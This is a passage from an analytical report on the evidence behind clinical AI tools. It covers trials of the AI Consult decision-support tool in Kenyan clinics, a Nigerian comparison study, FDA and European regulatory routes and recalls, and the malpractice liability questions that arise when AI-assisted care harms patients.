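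Language models helped with the sorting, so the count may be slightly off, and more trials have appeared since the search ended. A narrower review, KeAi's *Clinical trials on AI language model use in digestive healthcare* (2026), similarly reports only 14 randomised trials in digestive disease worldwide, ten of them still under way.

Even a randomised trial may measure only what doctors did. The Pakistani trial in which doctors saw planted errors scored their reasoning about written cases, so no patient could benefit or come to harm. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a trial in Kenyan clinics that did follow patients, checking after 14 days whether their treatment had failed.

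Trials are scarce partly because they are expensive, but more because they are slow. Churpek and colleagues enrolled their first patient in March 2019 and published in July 2026, with a pause of more than two years for the pandemic. MASAI took almost five years from its first patient to its final results. A language model may be obsolete within months, so by the time a trial's results are published, hospitals will probably be using a different one. Researchers can test a way of working instead of a particular model, for example by comparing AI-drafted letters with ordinary ones while the vendor keeps updating the tool. The result would be an average over several versions, which could hide the effect of a bad update in the middle of the trial unless somebody had logged which version wrote each letter.

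## One AI tool in Kenyan clinics, measured at four levels

Penda Health, a private company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an AI tool that researchers have studied at four levels. Separate studies measured how often clinicians used it, how sound its advice was, how many mistakes clinicians made with and without it, and how many patients failed to get better. The results were less impressive on the measures closer to patients' health.

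The tool, AI Consult, is built into the clinics' medical record system and runs on GPT-4o. Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe independently. Version 1 of the tool, from February 2024, gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button. Version 2, from January 2025, checks the notes automatically as the clinician writes them. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician can open or ignore, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The studies of usage and advice covered version 1, while the studies of mistakes and patients covered version 2, so the four sets of results don't all describe the same version.

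### Level 1: how often clinicians used it

*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) uses figures from the system's logs. Between February and September 2024, the share of visits in which clinicians used the tool rose from 4 to 47 percent. Clinicians rated 31 percent of its responses with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and 99.5 percent of those ratings were thumbs up. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations from July to September.

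Those are excellent numbers for new software, but clinicians can't give a thumbs down to a mistake they haven't noticed. In interviews, clinicians said they used the tool mainly for difficult or unfamiliar cases. Obong'o's team warns that overconfident clinicians may therefore not ask for help when they need it. Version 2 avoids this problem by checking every visit.

### Level 2: how good the advice was

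Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of Kenyan physicians review 1,469 randomly chosen records from those three months. All the records involved the tool's longest type of answer. Most clinicians preferred a summary, so the longest type made up only 15 percent of requests over the eight months that Obong'o's team studied.

The physicians found invented or inaccurate content in 50 responses (3.4 percent). In one, the model misread "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. The physicians judged 1,455 responses (99 percent) to be at least mostly in line with local guidelines, but they also found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8 percent), most often an unsuitable drug or a failure to mention a serious possible diagnosis. Since only 14 responses departed from the guidelines, a hospital that checked only guideline agreement would have missed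 at least 101 of the 115 potentially harmful responses.

Before clinicians consulted the tool, 547 of their records (37 percent) already contained a safety concern. After reading the advice, they removed the risk in 67 records and reduced it in another 51, though the paper's abstract describes all 118 risks as fully mitigated. Harmful advice reached the final notes in 67 records (the matching number is a coincidence).

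Clinicians therefore acted on 58 percent of the harmful advice but only 22 percent of the helpful advice. This may be because the harmful advice was often easier to follow, rather than because they preferred it. When the team audited the cases with major safety concerns, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician can follow such advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually means changing the plan.

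Penda's own quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports and found no patients hurt by the harmful advice. Such records often miss harm, and even if the team missed nothing, zero injuries among 67 patients would be compatible with a true injury rate of up to about 4 percent.

### Level 3: how many mistakes clinicians made

From January to April 2025, Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups across 39,849 visits, although the group sizes it reports add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

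In relative terms, clinicians with AI made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 percent.

The improvement in diagnosis and treatment became clear only after Penda's managers intervened. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about the same as the control group, for whom the tool ran without showing its alerts. The share fell to 20 percent after Penda coached clinicians, appointed a champion in each clinic and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. A clinic that buys the software without the coaching may not get the same results.

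Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29). Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. A more worrying problem is that the raters saw only the notes. The tool prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters with AI and 490 without. If two clinicians both ask about allergies but only one writes down the answer, that one will look better even though the care was identical.

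OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Seventeen of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Blinding the raters limits how much these ties could have affected the ratings, but not which results get the most attention. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) announces the fall in errors at the top and reports much further down that patients did not do significantly better.

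Penda's staff phoned patients eight days after their visits and reached fewer than 40 percent of them. Of those reached, 3.8 percent in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' reports can mislead. Those who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who hadn't (7.9 versus 12.3 percent), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

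Staff also filed 12 patient safety reports, seven in the AI group and five in the other. Each group had one death. In the group without AI, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died. The tool was running silently, so the clinician couldn't see the several red alerts in its log recommending a closer examination. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool produced red alerts recommending oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the alerts were unreliable early in the study and the system did not yet record whether anyone acknowledged them.

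Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice had created a new danger. In three reports, the tool had failed to correct an existing danger, such as a prescription for a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

### Level 4: what happened to patients

Four days after that study ended, a trial began in Penda's clinics with a patient outcome as its primary endpoint. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without version 2 and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The Gates Foundation paid for this one, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

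The endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned need for emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis, and death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in decided whether treatment had failed.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). Although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, the estimated odds of failure were lower with AI after adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

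The paper doesn't explain the reversal, but it most likely happened because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there will look worse. The table uses invented figures to show how this can happen.

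| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 2 of 200 (1.0%) | 16 of 800 (2.0%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

AI lowers the failure rate by one percentage point in each clinic, but the AI group does worse overall because most of its patients go to clinic A. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted figure is the better guide in such cases because it accounts for where patients were treated. The University of Birmingham gave the trial's raw rates, while NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported the adjusted figure, a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures. Both added that the difference wasn't statistically significant.

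The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Thirteen fewer would be a large improvement on a failure rate of about 20 per 1,000, while one more would mean the tool did slight harm. The estimates favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but there were only about 12 failures per clinic. The statistical model pulls estimates based on so few failures towards the average across clinics, so the 14 favourable results are not independent evidence.

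### Why better notes did not mean fewer failures

The notes improved. When physicians reviewed 2,000 visits from the trial, visits with AI had 74 percent higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and 71 percent higher odds for the treatment plan.

Many primary care patients have something like a cold, which gets better whatever the clinician decides. Without AI, 98 percent of patients had no treatment failure, so better decisions could have helped at most two patients in 100 within the two weeks. In the earlier study, raters had found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but most evidently had no effect that a patient would notice within days.

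Clinicians also did not act on some of the good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 percent of the tool's responses as safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 percent of cases and partly in another 57.3 percent. The tool made no measurable difference to antibiotic prescribing for fever or to the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. The trial added no incentives for clinicians to act on the alerts, whereas Penda had pushed them hard to do so in the earlier study.

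The control group may have benefited from AI too. Clinicians in the two groups worked side by side. All of Penda's clinics had version 1 in 2024, and some of the control group may have been using version 2 until a few days before the trial. Korom's team had found that clinicians learned from the tool. Among those who had it, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent.

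### When the judges have examined the patient

A less comfortable explanation is that the notes improved more than the care did. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar tool at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, using a design that could detect this. A community health worker saw each of 660 patients, wrote a care plan, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, so the AI's advice never affected treatment. The physician later rated both plans without being told which was which.

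The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients and said in 95 percent of cases that the AI had helped them provide better care. But among the 450 patients with usable ratings, the physicians who had examined them found errors in 64 percent of the original plans and 63 percent of the revised ones.

Academic physicians who hadn't met the patients also reviewed the notes for 59 of them. They thought the revised plans were clearly better, and by their count the share with an error fell by 16 percentage points. The physicians on site recorded a fall of only 4 points for the same patients, which could be due to chance.

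Laboratory tests gave little support to the more favourable view. After the AI's feedback, the health workers added 27 anaemia tests and 15 tests for urinary infection to their plans, but only one of each would have been positive. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. Dropping them would have avoided some pointless testing, but the AI did not significantly improve how well treatments matched the patients who needed them.

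The academics may still have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure, for which the AI's feedback led to more care. The academics had more training and may have known more about the long-term risks. Or the physicians on site may have judged, after talking to the patients, that the extra care wouldn't work. The patients in these 59 cases also aren't typical, because Abaluck and colleagues chose cases in which the physician on site had rated the original plan as very harmful or the two plans as very different.

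The Nigerian health workers had different training from Penda's clinical officers, and the tool was a prototype, so the result may not apply to Kenya. But most of the favorable evidence about AI Consult comes from physicians who read notes. If a clinician never notices a patient's swollen leg, it won't be in the notes, and neither the model nor the reviewer can take it into account.

### Rare harm

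The trial was too small to detect rare, severe harm, a limitation noted in the paper's discussion, although its abstract describes AI assistance as "safe". Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 27 hospital admissions and six deaths to the tool. In the main analysis, 14 patients with AI and 17 without were admitted or died. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so AI could have cut the odds of these events by as much as 70 percent or nearly doubled them.

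Even if the reviewers judged every case correctly, zero injuries among 4,693 patients would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 1,600. At Penda, which has about 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean about 250 injured patients annually. The trial also excluded people who needed emergency treatment when they arrived, the patients for whom bad advice could be most dangerous.

### What a buyer would have concluded

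Suppose another group of clinics was thinking of buying the tool and had evidence from only one level.

| Level | Version | Evidence | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Usage | 1 | Used in 47 percent of consultations, with 99.5 percent of ratings positive | Clinicians like it, so buy it |
| 2. Advice | 1 | 99 percent in line with guidelines, 7.8 percent potentially harmful | Promising, but add safeguards first |
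| 3. Clinicians' errors | 2 | 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors | Buy it, and pay for coaching too |
| 4. Patients | 2 | No clear change in treatment failures | Don't expect healthier patients within two weeks |

A sceptical buyer could reasonably conclude from the trial that the tool has no worthwhile benefit. Thousands of patients took part, the people judging the outcomes were blinded, and the measured prescribing hardly changed. The Nigerian study offers a plausible reason why reviewers of notes would see an improvement that patients don't experience.

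Alternatively, the trial may have been too small and too short. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 to 1 percent, which was very optimistic for a tool that had reduced treatment errors by 13 percent. They write that failures were rarer than expected, but the control group's failure rate was 2.0 percent, which matched their planning assumption. Bilal Mateen, a trial co-author who is working to introduce the tool in other countries, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

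This reading fits the numbers better, since most of the range from 13 fewer failures to one more favors the tool. That supports running a larger trial but doesn't show that the tool works. The case for a trial is strong because the model costs only about 4 cents per patient. If it prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, each failure prevented costs $8, before coaching and technical support.

A larger trial would also need to follow patients for longer. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home and his cold had cleared up within two weeks, the trial would probably have counted his treatment as a success.

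## What regulators require before an AI product is sold

Clinicians in Kenya had been using AI Consult with patients for more than a year when the trial of its effect on patients began. A company with a new drug has to run trials before selling it. The company usually gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers to find a safe dose (phase 1), then to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work (phase 2), and then runs large randomised trials (phase 3). It can sell the drug only after the FDA has reviewed the results.

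Most AI products go through nothing like this. The FDA regulates many of them as medical devices but does not regulate others. A company can usually sell a new device if it is similar enough to one already on the market.

### The routes to market

| Route | For | What the company must show | AI devices, 1995 to July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug application | New drugs | Substantial evidence of safety and benefit, usually from phase 3 trials | – |
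| 510(k) clearance | Devices similar to one already legally on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to the older device | 668 |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | That the device is safe and effective in its own right | 20 |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness | 3 |

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 97 percent of the devices it counted took the 510(k) route. Under this route, a new device must have the same intended use as an older device, called the predicate, and any new technology in it must not raise different questions about safety.

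For example, a company with software that flags possible strokes on brain scans can name a competitor's stroke software as the predicate, run its own model on, say, 300 stored scans with known diagnoses, and show that the results are about as good. The FDA can ask for more, but the 510(k) route doesn't require a company to test its product prospectively, on patients it follows from the start of a study.

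There is a good argument for not requiring a new trial of every product. If one stroke tool has already reduced disability in a large trial, making every competitor repeat it would cost a lot and teach doctors little. Makers of generic drugs don't repeat the original drug's trials either, but that drug did go through trials, whereas the first device in a 510(k) chain may never have had one. Lin and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can accumulate. If each new product is allowed to be two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, the fifth successor could be ten points worse than the original.

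Drug approval has also failed. The FDA approved the heart drugs encainide and flecainide before the CAST trial showed that they were killing patients.

### Three devices out of 1,357

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5 percent) to registered prospective trials, although their table classes four of the 34 trials as retrospective. Three devices (0.2 percent) had a trial whose primary endpoint was a patient outcome, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. In 28 of the trials, the primary endpoint was accuracy or another surrogate.

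The search method affects these numbers. Abulibdeh and colleagues used software to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages for 510(k) devices, then checked them by hand. They also searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device names alongside words such as "mortality". A company writes its summary when it applies for clearance, so the method could easily miss a trial that independent researchers started later. They acknowledge that they may also have missed unregistered studies and companies' private tests.

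The true number is therefore probably higher than three. But even if the search missed nine out of ten outcome trials, only about 30 devices, or 2 percent, would have had one. The review also had no comparison group of ordinary devices, so it can't show that AI devices are tested less than others.

### Does every device need a trial?

Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the 1,357 devices, and some radiology software does little more than sharpen an image or measure something in it. For example, a tool might measure the width of the aorta, the body's main artery. Surgeons generally consider repairing a bulge in a man's abdominal aorta once it reaches 5.5 cm, and earlier research supports that threshold, so the main question is whether the tool measures correctly. If it reads 3 mm too high, a man with a 5.3 cm bulge might have an operation he doesn't need. Researchers can find that error by comparing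 the tool's measurements with those of experts, without a randomised trial.

A sepsis alert is different because its value depends on what doctors do when it goes off. The kidney alerts in Connecticut and Rhode Island were almost always correct, but patients did no better. Radiologists found no more cancers with computer-aided mammography, even though it looked like a simple aid to reading images.

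The figure of three out of 1,357 overstates the gap, because many of those devices don't need an outcome trial. A fairer figure would count only the tools meant to change how doctors treat patients. Nobody can calculate it from this review, because the team didn't record how independently each device acts or how closely doctors supervise it.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose testing on stored data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and an outcome trial of at least 2,000 patients afterwards. Two thousand patients are too few to detect a benefit for many serious outcomes. If 2 percent of patients normally die, a trial with 1,000 patients in each group could reliably detect a benefit only if the tool cut the death rate to about 0.6 percent.

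### What the public summaries leave out

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind most clearances, and it is often the best public information a hospital can get. Lin and colleagues read the summaries for 691 AI devices. Of these, 496 (71.8 percent) reported no safety assessment. Almost half didn't give the study's design, and only 24 percent gave the device's sensitivity. Six summaries reported a randomised trial, and three reported patient outcomes.

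The FDA sees a much longer confidential file than the public summary, so a company whose summary reports no safety assessment may still have done safety tests. The other 195 summaries did report an assessment, but Lin and colleagues' examples include tests of electrical safety and checks that the software worked as designed, neither of which shows what happens to patients.

Safety reporting also got worse. Summaries included a safety assessment for 36.8 percent of devices cleared before 2021, but for only 13.4 percent of those cleared later.

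Among summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. If 30 of those 300 people have the disease and the tool finds 27 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 73 to 98 percent. A hospital would know only that the tool probably misses somewhere between one case in 50 and one in four.

### Recalls, and whether weak evidence predicts them

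In a recall, a company corrects or removes a product that is defective or could be dangerous. Hospitals often keep the device and install a software fix.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3 percent) accounted for 182 recall events, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 percent of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. One would expect such early faults if companies do much of their real testing on customers.

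Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. But devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds, and Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Big companies may also have more recalls because they sell more units, so more people can notice a fault. They also make scanners, which can break for reasons unrelated to AI. One recall that Lin and colleagues list was for lubricating grease that left marks on head scans.

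*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study that took hardware into account, followed 903 devices. Companies had recalled 43 of them.

| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
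| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled, but much of that gap disappears after adjustment for hardware and other differences. After adjustment, a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported problems has an estimated 3.7 percent chance of being recalled within a year if it has a clinical study and 4.9 percent if it doesn't.

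Ren and colleagues emphasise the devices with missing information, whose risk of recall at any given time was 39 percent higher than that of devices with a study (hazard ratio 1.39). The 95 percent credible interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so their true risk could also be somewhat lower. The researchers counted a factor as raising the risk if the probability of this was at least 80 percent in their model, a lenient standard. Combining software with hardware had a hazard ratio of 4.45, with an interval entirely above 1 (1.92 to 10.66).

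The adjustment may also have gone too far, because the model included faults that users and manufacturers reported after the device went on sale. If poor testing leads to faults and faults lead to recalls, adjusting for the faults hides part of the effect of poor testing. Weak evidence is probably associated with more recalls, but neither study shows how many recalls better trials would prevent. Recall counts also don't measure harm, since a company that never looks for faults will have few recalls.

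### Approving updates in advance

Clearance applies to a particular version of a device, and a company that makes a significant change normally has to apply again. This is awkward for developers who want to retrain a model every few months, so American law has allowed predetermined change control plans since 2022. The company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application.

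The maker of the stroke software might plan to retrain it every year on images from new brands of scanner. It could promise to release an update only if the new version finds at least 92 percent of strokes in a fixed set of test scans and does no worse than the old version on images from any brand. The plan could not cover detecting brain tumours, because that would be a new use.

This is much better than letting a company update its model at will, and it gives investigators a record of what each version was supposed to do. But an update can pass every test on stored scans and still hurt patients if, for example, doctors have come to trust the tool and check less. The plan also covers only changes the company makes deliberately. A model can get worse without being updated, because a hospital buys new equipment or starts treating different patients.

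### What falls outside device law

These rules don't apply to software that isn't legally a medical device. Epic's first sepsis model, which Abulibdeh and colleagues cite as a warning about poorly tested AI, reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance, so stricter clearance rules would not have stopped it.

American law has excluded some decision-support software from medical device regulation since 2016. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, and must give its recommendations to a health professional. That professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software. Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA generally expected such software to offer more than one option. The agency relaxed this in January 2026 and now doesn't intend to enforce device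 rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

That change is sensible in itself, since padding a list with bad options helps nobody. The weak point is the assumption that doctors who can check the advice will do so. In the experiments on automation bias, doctors had the patient's details in front of them and still followed bad advice. A language model can also give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer, which satisfies readers without helping them catch the mistake.

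AI scribes, also called ambient scribes, often fall outside device law because they are meant to help with paperwork. Their mistakes can still affect treatment, as the wrong drug names in NHS records show. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in notes that language models had written from consultations. They found invented content in 1.47 percent of the sentences, and the models left out 3.45 percent of what they should have included. If a note has 20 sentences and errors fall at random, about one note in four would contain something invented. Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, so fewer notes would be affected. The figures are averages across 18 versions of the system, and the team reduced the number of serious errors by improving its instructions to the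 models.

General chatbots are outside the FDA's authority, because whether software counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models said they had used one for mental health. A company needs the FDA's permission to sell an app as a treatment for depression, but may not need it to offer a chatbot that gives the same advice.

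### The FDA's consultation on generative AI

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none that used generative AI, which produces new text or images. According to MedTech Dive, many companies are staying with administrative tools until the rules are clearer. A few generative products are in an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real patients without premarket authorisation. One uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

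On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is not draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal powers it would need. As Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*, the FDA would rate each product by how independently it acts, from giving general information to working without supervision, and by how much harm a wrong output could cause.

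Companies would then test their products in a way loosely modelled on medical training. Standard tests, like exams for students, would check clinical knowledge and safe behaviour. "Clinical confirmation" would follow, using old records, actors playing patients, a prospective study or a silent trial, in which the tool runs on live patients' data but the people treating them don't see its output. A silent trial can show how accurate a tool is on a real ward, but not whether it would mislead doctors.

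The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The trade is attractive for models that change faster than anyone can run a trial. But it depends on somebody noticing when patients are hurt, and American hospitals missed about half of the harm events in the inspector general's review. The agency would need something better than today's incident reports, such as regular checks of stored outputs against patients' records.

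The consultation closed on October 19 with more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rating products by risk but wants companies to test specific tasks instead of claiming general "competency". It also worries that sharp boundaries between risk levels would tempt companies to design products around them. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance.

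Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that products for patients may need tighter controls, because people without medical training are less likely to recognise a mistake. The Chamber replies that a product isn't riskier just because a patient uses it, and that a tool which prepares questions for the next appointment is much safer than one which tells someone to change a dose today. The Chamber is right about that comparison, but a doctor is more likely than a patient to spot the same wrong dose from the same model, so regulators should also consider who will use the product.

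### Britain and the European Union

Britain is also rewriting its rules. Under the system that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) inherited, makers of much medical software can put it in the lowest risk class and certify it themselves. The MHRA has proposed moving much of this software into higher classes, where an outside body would have to check it. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend a framework for AI in healthcare. In October 2026, British and American officials were still discussing how to design rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

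Under the EU's device regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs a check by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a national government. If a wrong decision could kill someone, the software can fall into the highest risk class. Every manufacturer has to present clinical evidence, but for much software that evidence can come from stored data and published studies, so European approval doesn't mean anyone has run a trial on patient outcomes.

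The AI Act will add duties for medical AI that needs a notified body's approval, including managing risks, checking the quality of training data and making human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2027, but an amendment this year delayed them to August 2028.

The Act will also require these systems to keep automatic logs, and hospitals will have to retain the logs they control for at least six months. That would be long enough to investigate a stroke that happened seven weeks after a patient went home. But if the drafting tool isn't a medical device, as in the Dutch hospital, these duties may not apply.

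## Who answers for the harm

Regulators can keep a dangerous product off the market, but they don't compensate the people it injures. An injured patient usually has to sue the doctor, the hospital or the company that made the tool, and each kind of claim requires different proof.

### What a malpractice claim has to prove

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. A patient who sues for it has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor breached it by giving worse care than a reasonably competent colleague would have, that the breach caused an injury, and that a court can compensate the injury. The usual standard of proof is "more likely than not".

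A malpractice claim requires both harm and a breach of duty. Suppose a hospital letter leaves out a man's blood thinner, but a pharmacist notices and he never misses a dose. He can prove a breach, but he normally has no claim because he wasn't hurt. A patient who reacts badly to a correctly prescribed antibiotic has an injury but no claim, because nobody breached a duty. Negligence caused just over a quarter of the injuries that Brennan and colleagues counted in New York, so most of those patients had no good case.

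Causation can decide a case by itself. If the man stops taking his blood thinner and has a stroke, he can point out that these drugs prevent about two-thirds of strokes in people with his heart condition. It is therefore more likely than not that the drug would have prevented his. If it prevented only 40 percent of strokes, he would probably lose, and so would every patient like him, even though the omission had caused four in ten of their strokes. (Some American states avoid this result by compensating patients for a lost chance of a better outcome.)

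### A missed bleed

Suppose a woman of 50 goes to hospital with a sudden, severe headache. AI software reads her brain scan and reports no bleeding. The radiologist agrees, and the hospital sends her home. The next day a larger bleed leaves her unable to speak, and an expert later finds the first bleed on the original scan.

If she sues the radiologist, the main issue will be whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. The software's all-clear is no defence in itself, but it may help persuade a jury that the bleed was hard to see. She must also show that treatment on the first day would probably have prevented the second bleed.

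Hospitals are generally liable for the negligence of their employees, though many American radiologists are contractors. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example if it never tested the software on images from its own scanners. Smaller practices may be especially exposed. In a January poll of 328 practice leaders by MGMA, an association of American medical practices, 56 percent said they had no formal AI policy or oversight structure in place or in development (MGMA, 2026).

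She could also bring a product liability claim against the developer. Under strict product liability, a company must pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. The defect can be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. One missed bleed doesn't prove a defect, because software that works as specified still misses some. She would need evidence, for example, that a safer design was available or that the company knew its software missed small bleeds and didn't warn doctors.

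Whether patients can sue a device's maker also depends on how the device reached the market. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety. In 1996 it had allowed such claims over a device that had only 510(k) clearance. Most AI devices also have only 510(k) clearance, so their makers lack the stronger protection that premarket approval gives.

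A medical licensing board can reprimand a doctor or take away a licence, but it can't compensate an injured patient. It can act even when no one has been hurt, whereas a malpractice claim requires an injury. A radiologist who signs reports without looking at the scans could face discipline even if every patient turns out to be healthy.

In the reverse case, the software flags the bleed, the radiologist dismisses the alert as a false alarm, and the woman suffers the same injury.

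| Route | Doctor accepts a wrong all-clear | Doctor overrides a correct alert |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice claim against the doctor | Depends on whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed | The same test, but the alert suggests that the bleed was visible |
| Claim against the hospital | Possible for the doctor's negligence or for poor testing | Possible for the doctor's negligence, or for keeping a tool with so many false alarms that staff ignored it |
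| Product liability claim | Possible if she can prove a defect | Weak, because the software was right |
| Licensing board | Possible, even without an injury | Possible, even without an injury |

### How jurors might judge the doctor

Two experiments suggest that the AI's advice affects how people judge the doctor. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, 56 percent sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, and 50 percent did when AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that could be due to chance. When AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had overridden it, 73 percent sided with the patient. The pattern for lung cancer was similar,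 at 65, 64 and 79 percent respectively.

A radiologist who fears a lawsuit has a reason to accept every AI alert, even though false alarms lead to unnecessary tests. But among participants in the brain-bleed case who learned that half of the AI's alerts were false, only 49 percent sided with the patient.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor choosing a drug dose. The patient came to harm in every version of the scenario. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors gained no similar advantage by rejecting the advice.

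In both experiments, people read short summaries online. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case with each other, so these percentages don't predict verdicts. The difference between the percentages for accepting and overriding advice is more informative, because the injury was the same either way.

### What the software contract says

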